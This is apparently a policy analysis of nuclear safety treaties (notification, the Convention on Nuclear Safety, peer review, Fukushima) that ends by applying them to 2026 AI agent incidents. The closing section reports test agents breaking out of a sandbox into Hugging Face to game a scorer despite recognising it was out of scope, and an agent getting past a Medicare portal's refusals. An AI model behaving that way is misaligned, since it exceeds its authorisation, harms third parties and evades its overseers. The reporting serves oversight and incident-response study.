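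Governments now send notifications and requests for help through a secure IAEA website, the Unified System for Information Exchange in Incidents and Emergencies (USIE). According to the IAEA's *International Legal Framework for Nuclear Safety*, reforms after the 2011 Fukushima accident strengthened the practical arrangements for carrying out both conventions.

Governments also use the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), introduced in 1990, to describe how serious an event is. It runs from 1 to 7, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents, and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Chernobyl and Fukushima are the only accidents rated level 7. The country where the event happened chooses the rating and can revise it. INES helps officials explain an event to the public, but a rating does not by itself trigger the duty in Article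 2.

### Fukushima and the ruthenium cloud

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power that the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan needed to cool its reactors. According to *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (Burns, 2012), adequate cooling failed within hours at reactor 1, within 36 hours at reactor 3 and within 71 hours at reactor 2. Japan informed the IAEA of the emergency on the first day, so no foreign government had to infer the accident from its own radiation monitors. Japan continued to send reports as it evacuated more people and explosions damaged the buildings.

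The information Japan provided drew complaints. Japan first rated the accident at level 4, then raised it to 5 on 18 March and to 7 only on 12 April. Within days of the tsunami, the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, publicly asked for faster and more detailed reports, and he flew to Tokyo to press for them. In April the plant's operator discharged about 10,000 tonnes of slightly contaminated water into the Pacific, and South Korea complained that it had received no advance notice. Japan maintained that the discharge posed no significant danger to other countries. South Korea disagreed, but Article 1 leaves that judgement to the state where the accident occurs.

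In late September and early October 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that forms in nuclear fuel. They found almost no other radioactive fission products, which made a reactor accident unlikely and a release from a plant that processes spent fuel or makes radiation sources more likely. The IAEA asked governments for their measurements and any known cause, but none reported a release of its own.

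In November, France's radiation safety institute calculated from the winds that the cloud had most likely started between the Volga and the Urals. Russia's Mayak reprocessing plant is in the southern Urals, and the Russian weather service confirmed high readings nearby, but the state nuclear company Rosatom denied any accident there. Scientists who later pooled measurements from across Europe also pointed to Mayak, but no state has accepted responsibility.

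It is harder to show that anyone violated the convention. The concentrations over Europe were too low to endanger health, so the source state could argue that the release had no "radiological safety significance" for any other state. But the French institute judged that a release of that size in France would have required measures to protect people within a few kilometres. Under the Dutch test of 1986, that might have made the release notifiable.

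The 1986 negotiators had also dropped a proposed article that would have required affected states to send their radiation measurements to the IAEA for distribution. Argentina's expert called the article vital and regretted its loss. In 2017 governments shared such measurements voluntarily, and these narrowed down the source of the release, although no one admitted to it. The IAEA could collect the measurements, but the convention gave it no right to inspect the suspected plant.

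It is uncertain how many times states have formally invoked Article 2, because governments use the same portal for compulsory notices, voluntary reports and ordinary exchanges of information. A government can also tell the IAEA about an accident without first conceding that it meets every condition in Article 1, as Japan's reports in 2011 illustrate. Nobody can therefore judge the convention by a simple compliance rate. The two cases suggest that it works tolerably well when an accident is too visible to hide, and poorly when a state can plausibly deny that one happened.

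### No payment for damage abroad

West European governments put their losses from Chernobyl at hundreds of millions of dollars, mainly from contaminated food. Neither of the 1986 conventions provides compensation for such losses. Austria's expert called for urgent work on liability. Luxembourg's expert objected that a state could cause an accident, send help to a country it had contaminated, and then demand reimbursement. He wanted those responsible for the contamination to pay for both the damage and the assistance.

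Older treaties did deal with liability, chiefly the Paris Convention of 1960, for Western Europe, and the Vienna Convention of 1963, open to countries worldwide. Both make the operator of a nuclear plant liable without fault, so victims have to prove that the accident caused their losses but not that anyone was careless. Claims go to the operator alone, even if a supplier's faulty part was to blame. In return, the law can cap what the operator owes. The operator must also carry insurance or other financial security, up to a required amount, so that there is money to pay victims.

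The Soviet Union had joined neither treaty, so foreign farmers could not use these rules against it. It refused to discuss compensation, arguing that Western food restrictions had been unnecessary and that no international legal mechanism existed for determining liability. No government brought a formal international claim, although some reserved the right to. Soviet membership of the Vienna Convention might not have helped the farmers much, because the convention allowed a state to cap an operator's liability at $5 million in gold value when it was drafted, or roughly $50 million at 1986 gold prices. Western governments were reporting far larger losses. Later agreements raised the amounts, but Burns found in 2012 that too few states had joined the liability treaties, particularly the modernised versions.

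## The Convention on Nuclear Safety before and after Fukushima

The two conventions of 1986 apply once a reactor has failed or is about to fail, and neither obliges a government to run its reactors safely beforehand. Experts worked on a treaty on reactor safety in seven meetings between May 1992 and February 1994, according to the IAEA's record of the talks. Governments adopted it in June 1994 as the Convention on Nuclear Safety, and it came into force on 24 October 1996. Japan belonged from the start and had gone through four rounds of review before three of its reactors melted down in March 2011, so Fukushima is the natural test of whether the convention works.

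### What the convention requires

The *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) covers only land-based civil nuclear power plants and the fuel and waste facilities on the same site. It excludes research reactors, submarines, floating power plants and stand-alone fuel factories. It therefore does not cover the Mayak reprocessing plant, the suspected source of the ruthenium cloud, although the notification convention covers plants of that kind. New reactor designs have made the definition of a covered plant harder to apply. In April 2026 the parties agreed only to consider how they might discuss that definition.

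The preamble leaves responsibility for safety with the state that has jurisdiction over the plant. Under Article 9, that state must ensure that the licence holder, usually an electricity company, bears the prime responsibility. The most important duties are these:

| Article | What the state must do |
|---|---|
| 6 | Review plants that already exist, urgently make all "reasonably practicable" improvements, and plan to shut any plant that cannot be upgraded |
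| 7 | Set safety rules, license plants, inspect them and enforce the rules |
| 8 | Give a regulator enough authority, staff and money, and separate it effectively from bodies that promote nuclear energy |
| 14 | Have safety assessed before construction, before start-up and throughout a plant's life |
| 16 | Keep tested emergency plans, and inform its own people and any neighbouring states likely to be affected |
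| 17 | Evaluate the hazards of each site, re-evaluate them as necessary, and consult neighbours that a new plant might affect |
| 18 | Require several layers of protection against a release, and technology proven by experience, testing or analysis |

The convention sets no numerical limits in these articles, such as how large a flood a plant must survive or how likely a meltdown may be, because the negotiators chose fundamental principles over detailed standards. Most of the duties are to "take the appropriate steps", and each state decides what is appropriate.

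Article 6 gives governments considerable room to decide when to close a reactor that cannot be upgraded. Suppose an old reactor supplies a fifth of a country's electricity and its owner cannot bring it up to modern standards. The government should shut it down "as soon as practically possible", but may consider the country's energy needs and the social, environmental and economic effects when setting the date. It could keep the reactor running until a replacement was ready, perhaps ten years later, and still claim to comply.

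The preamble describes the treaty as an "incentive Convention". The treaty provides for no inspectors or penalties and gives foreigners no right to visit a plant. Under Article 29, states that disagree about what it means must consult at one of their meetings. By contrast, the notification convention lets states that have not opted out take disputes to arbitration or the International Court of Justice.

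The Convention gives countries an incentive to comply by making them explain themselves. Every three years, officials must describe in writing how their country has carried out each article, and their counterparts at foreign regulators can question them about it. Weaknesses found at one review come up again at the next. A regulator that wants more staff can also show the criticism to the finance ministry.

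### One round of review

The tenth round ended in April 2026. Its timetable followed the IAEA's *Guidelines regarding the Review Process under the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2023) fairly closely.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 5 September 2024 | The parties form country groups and choose officers |
| 1 September 2025 | National reports are due |
| 15 December 2025 | Written questions are due |
| 16 March 2026 | Answers are due |
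| 13–24 April 2026 | The parties meet in Vienna |

Most of the review takes place in country groups. To form them, the secretariat ranks countries by the number of reactors they operate and puts one of the top-ranked countries in each group. It distributes the remaining reactor countries by lot and then adds those without reactors. Each group therefore mixes large and small programmes from different regions. Any party may send questions about any national report, but members of a group should study one another's reports in detail.

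Each group has a rapporteur from a country outside it, who drafts a review report on every member two weeks before the meeting. In Vienna, the country under review gives a short presentation, answers the main questions and takes part in a discussion. The group then settles the final text. It can record a "challenge" (a difficult issue or a weakness that needs fixing) or a "suggestion" (an action that would improve how the country carries out the convention). It can also commend a "good practice" that few others have adopted.

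All of this requires consensus, and the country under review is a full member of its own group. As written, the guidelines apparently allow it to block a criticism it dislikes, although the report should also mention points of disagreement.

Finally, the rapporteurs present their findings to all the parties, who adopt a public summary by consensus. The summary lists the countries that failed to report but does not link any safety criticism to a named country. The debates are confidential, and only the parties can read the country review reports. The secretariat publishes the national reports within 90 days unless a state objects to the release of its own.

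The public thus sees mainly what governments write about themselves and any praise they choose to repeat. Governments have no duty to announce less favorable reviews. After the 2026 meeting, the Lithuanian regulator VATESI announced in *Lithuania's success in implementing the provisions of the Convention on Nuclear Safety* that all participants had agreed that Lithuania was meeting its obligations.

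### Who took part in 2026

The convention now has 98 parties: 97 states and Euratom, the European atomic energy community. Of these, 87 attended the tenth meeting in Vienna, according to its *Summary Report* (2026). The share was almost the same at the previous meeting, in March 2023, when 81 of 91 parties took part, according to the yearbook entry *Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS)*.

Parties are legally required to attend and report, but in 2026 eleven did not attend and thirteen filed no report. Another eleven filed late, including China, which has one of the world's largest reactor fleets. Thirty-three parties asked no written questions. The Summary Report says that such gaps weaken the review and that the two previous presidents had also complained about them.

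The missing reports and questions matter less for safety than they might appear to, because none of the thirteen countries without a report operates a nuclear power plant, and of the thirty-three that asked no questions, only Mexico does. The other parties sent 5,481 questions, an average of 56 for each party to the convention. Only 79 questions went unanswered, and 156 were answered late.

The groups identified 164 challenges, 57 suggestions and 22 good practices. They also praised 207 "areas of good performance", which need only be significant achievements for the country concerned. The parties admitted that the groups had again applied different standards for praise. The groups also had little time, since the seven of them heard 79 national presentations in five days, an average of more than two per group per day.

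One party told the meeting that it could only partly fulfil its obligations because it had lost one of its plants in an armed conflict. The text does not name the country, but a footnote about other states' objections includes the initials of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant. The British government said in its *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) that Russia's presence there was preventing Ukraine's authorities from regulating the plant effectively. Both Russia and Ukraine attended. The review could record the dispute, but the convention has no provision for returning the plant to the Ukrainian regulator's control.

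### Reviews that operators run

Electricity companies also send reviewers into one another's plants. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Operators around the world founded a similar body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), in 1989, three years after Chernobyl.

An INPO team typically spends about two weeks at a plant every two years, watching crews work, inspecting equipment and interviewing staff. INPO then grades the plant from 1 to 5. The industry's mutual insurer considers the grade when setting premiums, and chief executives learn how their plants compare with everyone else's. A bad grade therefore costs the company money and embarrasses the chief executive, who has the power to fix the problem. At the Convention's review meetings in Vienna, by contrast, government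 officials answer for plants they don't run.

Operators also have a selfish reason to press careless competitors to improve, because an accident on the other side of the world can put them out of business. After Fukushima, Germany closed eight reactors even though nothing about the reactors themselves had changed.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows the strength and the limits of this pressure. INPO had criticised the plant for years with little effect before the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut it in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's directors that Peach Bottom was an embarrassment to the industry and the nation, and the company's chairman and president soon left. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees argued that INPO's influence depended partly on the government regulator in the background.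 Peach Bottom fits that argument, since the company changed its leaders only after the NRC had closed the plant.

WANO has less leverage over its members because it works across dozens of legal systems, and a poor review does not have the same financial consequences everywhere. Before 2011 it visited plants about once every six years. It now aims for every four, and its teams now also examine emergency preparedness. WANO also reviews new plants before they start up. Its *Industry Guideline Pre Operational Safety Reviews* (2025) is meant to give companies building their first reactor practical guidance on preparing for these reviews and following them up, which plant managers had lacked.

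Both bodies keep their plant reviews confidential, which encourages candour but prevents outsiders from checking whether a company has acted on them. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned Fukushima Daiichi, belonged to WANO, and its membership did not prevent the accident. The operators' reviews probably have more effect than the convention's, especially in the United States, but they still need managers who will act or a regulator who can make them act.

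The two systems overlap a little. INPO, the operators' own body, helped the NRC prepare *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), the country's report on itself under the convention.

### The wave at Fukushima Daiichi

TEPCO built Fukushima Daiichi on ground it had cut down to 10 metres above sea level, with the seawater pumps lower still. The plant's licence was based on a tsunami of 3.1 metres, a figure taken from the waves that reached the coast after the 1960 earthquake in Chile. The company later raised the figure, but it remained too low.

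| Feature or estimate | Metres above sea level |
|---|---|
| Tsunami assumed in the original licence | 3.1 |
| Ground level at the seawater pumps | 4 |
| TEPCO's revised design estimate, 2002 | 5.7 |
| TEPCO's revised design estimate, 2009 | 6.1 |
| Ground level at reactors 1 to 4 | 10 |
| Flood level on 11 March 2011 | 14 |
| TEPCO's internal trial calculation, 2008 | up to 15.7 |

The earthquake had already cut off outside power, and the flood wrecked the cooling pumps, most of the emergency generators and much of the wiring. Three years earlier, TEPCO's engineers had calculated a tsunami of about this size, based on a government research body's view of where large earthquakes might occur. Managers treated the result as hypothetical and asked for further study. TEPCO showed it to the regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

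Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The commission that Japan's parliament appointed to investigate the Fukushima accident held more than 900 hours of hearings and interviews with 1,167 people. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012) called the disaster "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO.

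According to the commission, NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity. NISA knew that TEPCO had not prepared for this, but gave the company no specific instructions. In another case, NISA told operators that they need not plan for a long loss of power, and then asked them to write the justification for that decision. The commission called this regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. It said NISA's independence from the operators and from the ministries promoting nuclear energy was "a mockery".

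The IAEA's report on the accident (2015) is milder. In its foreword, Yukiya Amano, then Director General, wrote that several bodies had shared responsibility for regulation and that it was not always clear who had authority. He also blamed a widespread assumption that Japanese plants were too safe for an accident on this scale, and said neither regulators nor the government had challenged it. The Japan Times (2015), which obtained the report early, quoted its finding that the plant had weaknesses nobody had fully evaluated with the kind of risk analysis recommended in IAEA standards.

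The two reports differ more on motive than on what went wrong. By either account, Japan had not met requirements already in the convention. Article 8 requires an effective separation between the regulator and the promoters of nuclear energy. Article 14 requires safety assessments that account for significant new information, and Article 17 requires site hazards to be re-evaluated when necessary.

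### What the reviewers could have known

Before the accident, the parties held review meetings in 1999, 2002, 2005 and 2008, according to Nuklearesicherheit.de's *Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS)*. Their *Summary Report* of the 2008 meeting described the discussions as "frank and open".

Foreign officials reading Japan's reports could hardly have discovered the wave calculation, which TEPCO had not yet given even to NISA. A country group spends only part of a day on each member, which is too little time to audit flood models. The regulator's position was easier to see, because a national report from NISA's time has a chapter on Article 8 and the bodies that were supposed to satisfy it. Japan's present Nuclear Regulation Authority keeps that report on its website.

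The IAEA had also reviewed NISA directly through its Integrated Regulatory Review Service, a peer review of national regulators that is separate from the convention and requires a government's invitation. A team visited Tokyo from 25 to 30 June 2007 (*Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan*, 2007). The Japan Times' *Time to give nuke watchdog teeth* (2011) says that the IAEA advised Japan in 2007 to secure the regulator's independence and had to repeat the advice after the accident.

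In 2007 the review team accepted that NISA was effectively independent of the ministry's energy agency and suggested only that legislation could reflect this more clearly. A government that did not want to change anything could read this as approval. The reviewers identified the right problem, but they underestimated it and could not require the government to act.

### Switzerland's attempt to change Article 18

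Switzerland proposed a stricter Article 18 in December 2013. The amendment would have required designers and builders of nuclear power plants to aim to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases "causing long-term off-site contamination". More importantly, it would have applied the same objectives to existing plants, to identify and carry out safety improvements.

The amendment would have changed little for new reactors, since modern designs already pursue those aims. But most of the world's reactors were decades old, and their owners might have had to fit them with stronger containment or filtered vents. Article 6 already required "reasonably practicable" improvements to old plants. The amendment would have set a goal for those improvements, and other countries could have judged them against it.

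At the spring 2014 review meeting, two-thirds of the parties voting agreed to send the proposal to a diplomatic conference. Hans Wanner, the head of the Swiss regulator ENSI, called this a success but warned that "we haven't crossed the finishing line yet" (ENSI 2014).

The convention's rules still made it difficult to bring the amendment into force. Adoption required the votes of 52 of the 77 parties. At least 58 then had to ratify the amendment before it could take effect, so 20 unwilling countries could have blocked it. Even if it took effect, it would bind only the countries that had ratified it, so any country could exempt its own reactors by not ratifying.

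The United States lobbied against the proposal, and Russia and Canada signalled that they opposed it too, according to Dahl's *US, Europeans row over post-Fukushima nuclear safety step*. A senior American official said the amendment would be divisive and would damage the convention, and compared it to putting a Ferrari engine into a Volkswagen. A European diplomat thought the real issue for opponents was national sovereignty.

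Ratifying the amendment would have taken years, and critics argued that this would delay improvements that the declaration of a common aim could start at once. Some diplomats feared that a more punishing treaty would put off countries already reluctant to accept full peer review, as Nasralla (2015) reported in *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact*. Others said it was unclear what an obligation to upgrade would mean technically. Cost was also a reason, though a less comfortable one. Critics pointed out that American companies had already spent billions of dollars on safety since Fukushima, and Wanner said many countries feared huge bills for refitting old plants.

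A working group under Rafael Grossi, then Argentina's ambassador and now head of the IAEA, met at least eight times and concluded that consensus on the amendment was impossible. Grossi had a substitute ready when the conference opened in Vienna on 9 February 2015, and the parties adopted it that day as the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety. The IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015) contains the text.

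The declaration keeps most of the Swiss aims. Under it, builders should design new plants to avoid early radioactive releases and any release large enough to require long-term protective measures. Owners should regularly assess existing plants against the same objective and make timely improvements where these are "reasonably practicable or achievable". The parties also agreed to cover these principles in their national reports, but the principles only "guide them, as appropriate" and create no new legal duty.

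Wanner defended the compromise in ENSI's *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*. He thought the declaration was in some respects more specific than Switzerland's proposed amendment. He said forcing a vote would have been counterproductive, because the amendment would not have covered reactors in countries such as the United States, China and India. The countries willing to ratify it were mainly those without nuclear plants and those, like Switzerland and France, whose laws already contained similar requirements.

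Neither the convention's binding duties nor the declaration carries a penalty, so the legal difference between the amendment and the declaration was smaller internationally than the dispute suggests. The difference might have mattered more at home, where regulators or campaigners could have used a ratified obligation in court. That may be why governments with many old reactors cared so much about avoiding one.

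The parties reaffirmed the declaration in 2023, and in their 2026 summary they wrote that the national reports confirmed "continued alignment" with it. Governments wrote those reports themselves, so they are weak evidence that old plants are safer.

### Has the convention prevented accidents?

The record since the convention came into force in October 1996 looks encouraging at first. If we count only accidents that melted large parts of a commercial reactor's core, two happened before then, at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and one has happened since, at Fukushima. The world's power reactors had run for a total of roughly 8,000 reactor-years by that date (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year) and have run for about 13,000 since. The rate of such accidents has therefore fallen from one in 4,000 reactor-years to one in 13,000.

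Three accidents are too few to support much of a conclusion. Suppose the danger had never changed. Each accident would then have had a 13 in 21 chance, or 62%, of falling in the later period, simply because that period contains more reactor-years. The chance that no more than one of the three would do so is

3 × 0.62 × 0.38² + 0.38³ ≈ 0.32

Luck alone would produce a record at least this good about one time in three. The improvement nearly disappears if one counts melted reactors instead of accidents. Three reactors melted at Fukushima, so the rate was one per 4,000 reactor-years before the convention and about one per 4,300 after it. Including smaller accidents, such as the partial melting of fuel at Saint-Laurent in France in 1980, would make the earlier period look worse.

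Researchers can get a larger sample by including less serious events. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, a 2017 statistical study by Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, examined nuclear accidents costing more than $20 million. It found that the rate per reactor had fallen since the 1970s, dropping significantly after Chernobyl and then settling at roughly three accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. It also found that the most expensive accidents dominate the total cost, so a fall in the number of accidents does not prove an equal fall in the danger.

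The timing makes it hard to attribute safety improvements after Chernobyl to the convention. The accident happened in 1986, ten years before the treaty took effect, and many other things changed afterwards. Soviet engineers modified the remaining Chernobyl-type reactors, operators founded WANO, and companies gained experience. The European Union also made Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria agree to close old Soviet-designed reactors as a condition of membership, a far stronger inducement than anything in Article 6.

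The Convention's effect on safety is hard to measure because almost every country with a power reactor has joined, so there is no useful comparison group. Iran has not joined, but it has only one working plant, which is too few for statistical analysis. Accident data also cannot show when a foreign regulator's question led someone to replace a faulty valve and so prevented an accident.

Defenders of the convention can argue that it was never meant to police its members. Nearly every country with nuclear power takes part, including two that are at war with each other, and the convention has made them answer thousands of technical questions. A reactor's operators and national regulators understand it best, and they may admit weaknesses to colleagues that they would hide from an inspector who could punish them. A tougher treaty would have fewer members and would lose the countries with the most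 reactors. The convention also requires members to create a separate regulator, which gives countries building their first plant a useful starting point that their own industry might not have offered.

Critics can reply that the convention failed at the task it was designed for. Through four rounds of review, Japan's regulator openly belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and nobody could make Japan change this. Because the debates were confidential, the Japanese public could not learn what foreign experts thought. A state can help word the criticism of itself, or skip the meeting, with almost no consequences. When Switzerland tried to fix one part of the system, the countries with the most to upgrade led the opposition.

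Japan's later history gives some support to both views. In 2012, Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which was outside the ministry. An IAEA team found in January 2016 that the new body had shown independence and transparency (IAEA, 2016), but inspections were still weak. According to Phys.org's *IAEA: Japan nuclear regulation should improve skills, law* (2016), a Japanese regulator who had assisted the team said that the 2007 mission had raised the same issue and Japan had never acted on it.

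This time Japan acted on the advice, changing the law in 2017 and starting a new inspection system in 2020. The authority invited the IAEA back in early 2026 and published the results that May (*2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA*, 2026). Between 2007 and 2016, the advice on inspections hardly changed and the IAEA gained no new power to enforce it, but Japan suffered a disaster and got a regulator that wanted the advice. Peer review seems to help regulators who are already trying to improve, so an AI version would need such regulators to exist first.

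## The AI agent incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into computer systems that nobody had told them to enter. An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser. Two of these break-ins left enough evidence to test how the nuclear rules would apply. In June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not hear about it until September. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing got into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets.

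### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Each agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, from a practice target, and its instructions allowed it to get in only by exploiting one specified flaw. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet.

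Some of the tasks were probably impossible. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 tasks were 22% of the test but made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised inside a shared software store. Agents also reached the internet through that store. Between 11 and 13 July, they used exposed login details and security flaws to run commands on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets, and copied four private code repositories.

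OpenAI let three outside researchers spend six days on its premises examining the records. Two were from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one was from Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Roughly 95% of those involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

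Hugging Face noticed the attack first and cut the agents off on 13 July. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had reported the attack to law enforcement. Hugging Face did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

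On 19 July an alert warned OpenAI's staff that agents were breaking into the company's infrastructure. The next day, staff found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files. The two companies compared evidence, and OpenAI told Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop this. On 27 June an alert led responders to ExploitGym agents using the software store as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had gained administrator access to the store. OpenAI rebuilt the store, closed the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, but the agents had a new message board the next day.

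### What the agents were after

Misuse, as defined here, depends on a person's intent. The agents' motives still matter as evidence of what people had asked them to do. If somebody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, this would be misuse, but Wijk and colleagues found no sign of that. As far as they could tell, all or nearly all of the agents had started with ordinary ExploitGym tasks.

The best evidence of motive is the agents' chain of thought, the text a model generates as it works through a problem. Within hours of setting up their main message board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags without carrying out the attacks. But they inferred from a paper about ExploitGym that the scorer, the program that marks the test, would examine their records and reject flags obtained that way. They then looked for ways to fool the scorer, and many expected to find clues at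 Hugging Face.

The researchers classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The scorer interested 97 of them and was the main motive for about 60. Roughly 30 were mainly after solutions or other agents' records. OpenAI instead emphasizes the agents' attempts to steal the answers. On either account, the agents were cheating on a test and did not aim to damage Hugging Face. Their inference about the scorer was also wrong, because OpenAI had not included any such check. They could have passed by handing in the flags they already had.

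The agents' chains of thought contradict Fortune's (2026) July report that the AI did not know it was hacking. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra". Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. One agent refused to take part. The researchers found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none of these agents did so.

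These findings have weaknesses. The researchers had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read most of the material. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. They also had no time to check the classification of motives carefully.

OpenAI also set the period under investigation and could remove confidential information from the published text. The researchers state that it removed nothing else important to their conclusions without disclosing it. They admit they kept in mind while drafting that their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders. The IAEA's safety missions, which also depend on an invitation, face the same difficulty.

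### The Medicare portal

The task in the Australian case was innocuous. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI had asked an experimental model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. The task was part of internal training and evaluation, and the model lacked the full protections of OpenAI's public products.

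Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, a government agency. The portal refused some of its requests, but the agent found a way around this. It ran commands, wrote files, and retrieved internal files, login credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor". Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) said the incident may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

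Nobody noticed the breach until August, when OpenAI discovered it while reviewing its earlier training and tests because of the Hugging Face affair. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from documents released in parliament on 23 November. The agency's security staff opened the email 35 and a half hours after it arrived. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator. The email also said that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to credentials, but the company's later public statement contradicts this.

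Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney. "Our response here was not good enough," he said, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Kwon called the breach accidental and said OpenAI was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. He said the company would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

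### How long each warning took

| Step | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents get in | 11 July | 19 June |
| Victim detects the intrusion | By 13 July | Did not detect it |
| OpenAI finds that its agents were involved | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI tells the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| Public learns that OpenAI's agents did it | 21 July | 24 September |
| Time from entry to notice | 9 days | 83 days |

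The Medicare delay was just under 83 days. The usual figure, given in TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, is 84 days, but that counts from 18 June in American time to 10 September in Australian time. It was already 19 June in Australia when the agent got in, and still 9 September in America when the email arrived.

Nobody knew about the breach for the first 54 of those days, so a duty to report it could not have helped, though better monitoring might have. For the other 29 days, OpenAI knew about it but Australia did not. The Soviet Union took 68 hours to announce Chernobyl, but each hour of delay mattered more there because fallout was spreading.

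OpenAI informed Hugging Face much sooner, about a day after its own alert. By then Hugging Face had announced the attack and gone to the police. In the Australian case OpenAI was the only party that knew, and it waited a month. Two cases are not enough to establish a pattern, but Fukushima and the ruthenium cloud differed in the same way.

### Other breaches and badly built tests

By September, Anthropic and Meta had also reported breaches by their own agents, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*, and Google has made a disclosure too. Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, counted 19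 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about one run in twelve. The Decoder reported that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

These events do not all have the same cause. Companies blamed several of them on misconfiguration, meaning that people had set up the test wrongly. Suppose engineers tell an agent to break into a practice network but accidentally connect that network to the internet. The agent then attacks a real company's server that looks like part of the exercise. The agent is trying to do what the engineers asked, and they can prevent a repeat by fixing the connection.

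OpenAI's test also had faults, especially the impossible tasks and the insecure software store. But agents had written in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds and continued anyway, and fixing the network would not change that behavior. OpenAI described the actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". It also found that training had made the problem worse. During one training run, the model behind most of the attack was rewarded for probing its surroundings in unintended ways, and it did so increasingly often.

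The agents' contacts with three other Australian bodies show how fine the distinction can be. At the crime statistics bureau in New South Wales, a public tool supplied the credentials that the agent used. At Victoria's health department, agents used an access key exposed online, and OpenAI could not say how much of the data should have been open to them. Lax website security contributed a good deal to both cases. At the Institute of Health and Welfare, agents apparently obtained only public data, but they had also tried and failed to get past access controls. Marles called the contacts with all three bodies "entirely normal". That seems too generous for the failed attempts, which were misaligned conduct even though they did no harm.

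Under an accident regime, a warning could go out before the cause was established, because the organisation receiving it has to secure its systems either way. A later review of the developer's safety practices would need to establish the cause, because a faulty connection and a badly trained model need different repairs.

### Small harm and a short loss of oversight

Neither incident did much known damage. Hugging Face lost private code and credentials and had to clean up its systems. Australia lost aggregate statistics and internal files from an ageing portal. Neither was a loss of control in the sense used here, because OpenAI could regain control easily. On 19 July, its staff began shutting down the test about five and a half hours after the alert.

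However, OpenAI's control did not end the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI did not yet know about the attack. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, and the researchers could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Some agents were still active inside OpenAI's own systems a week later.

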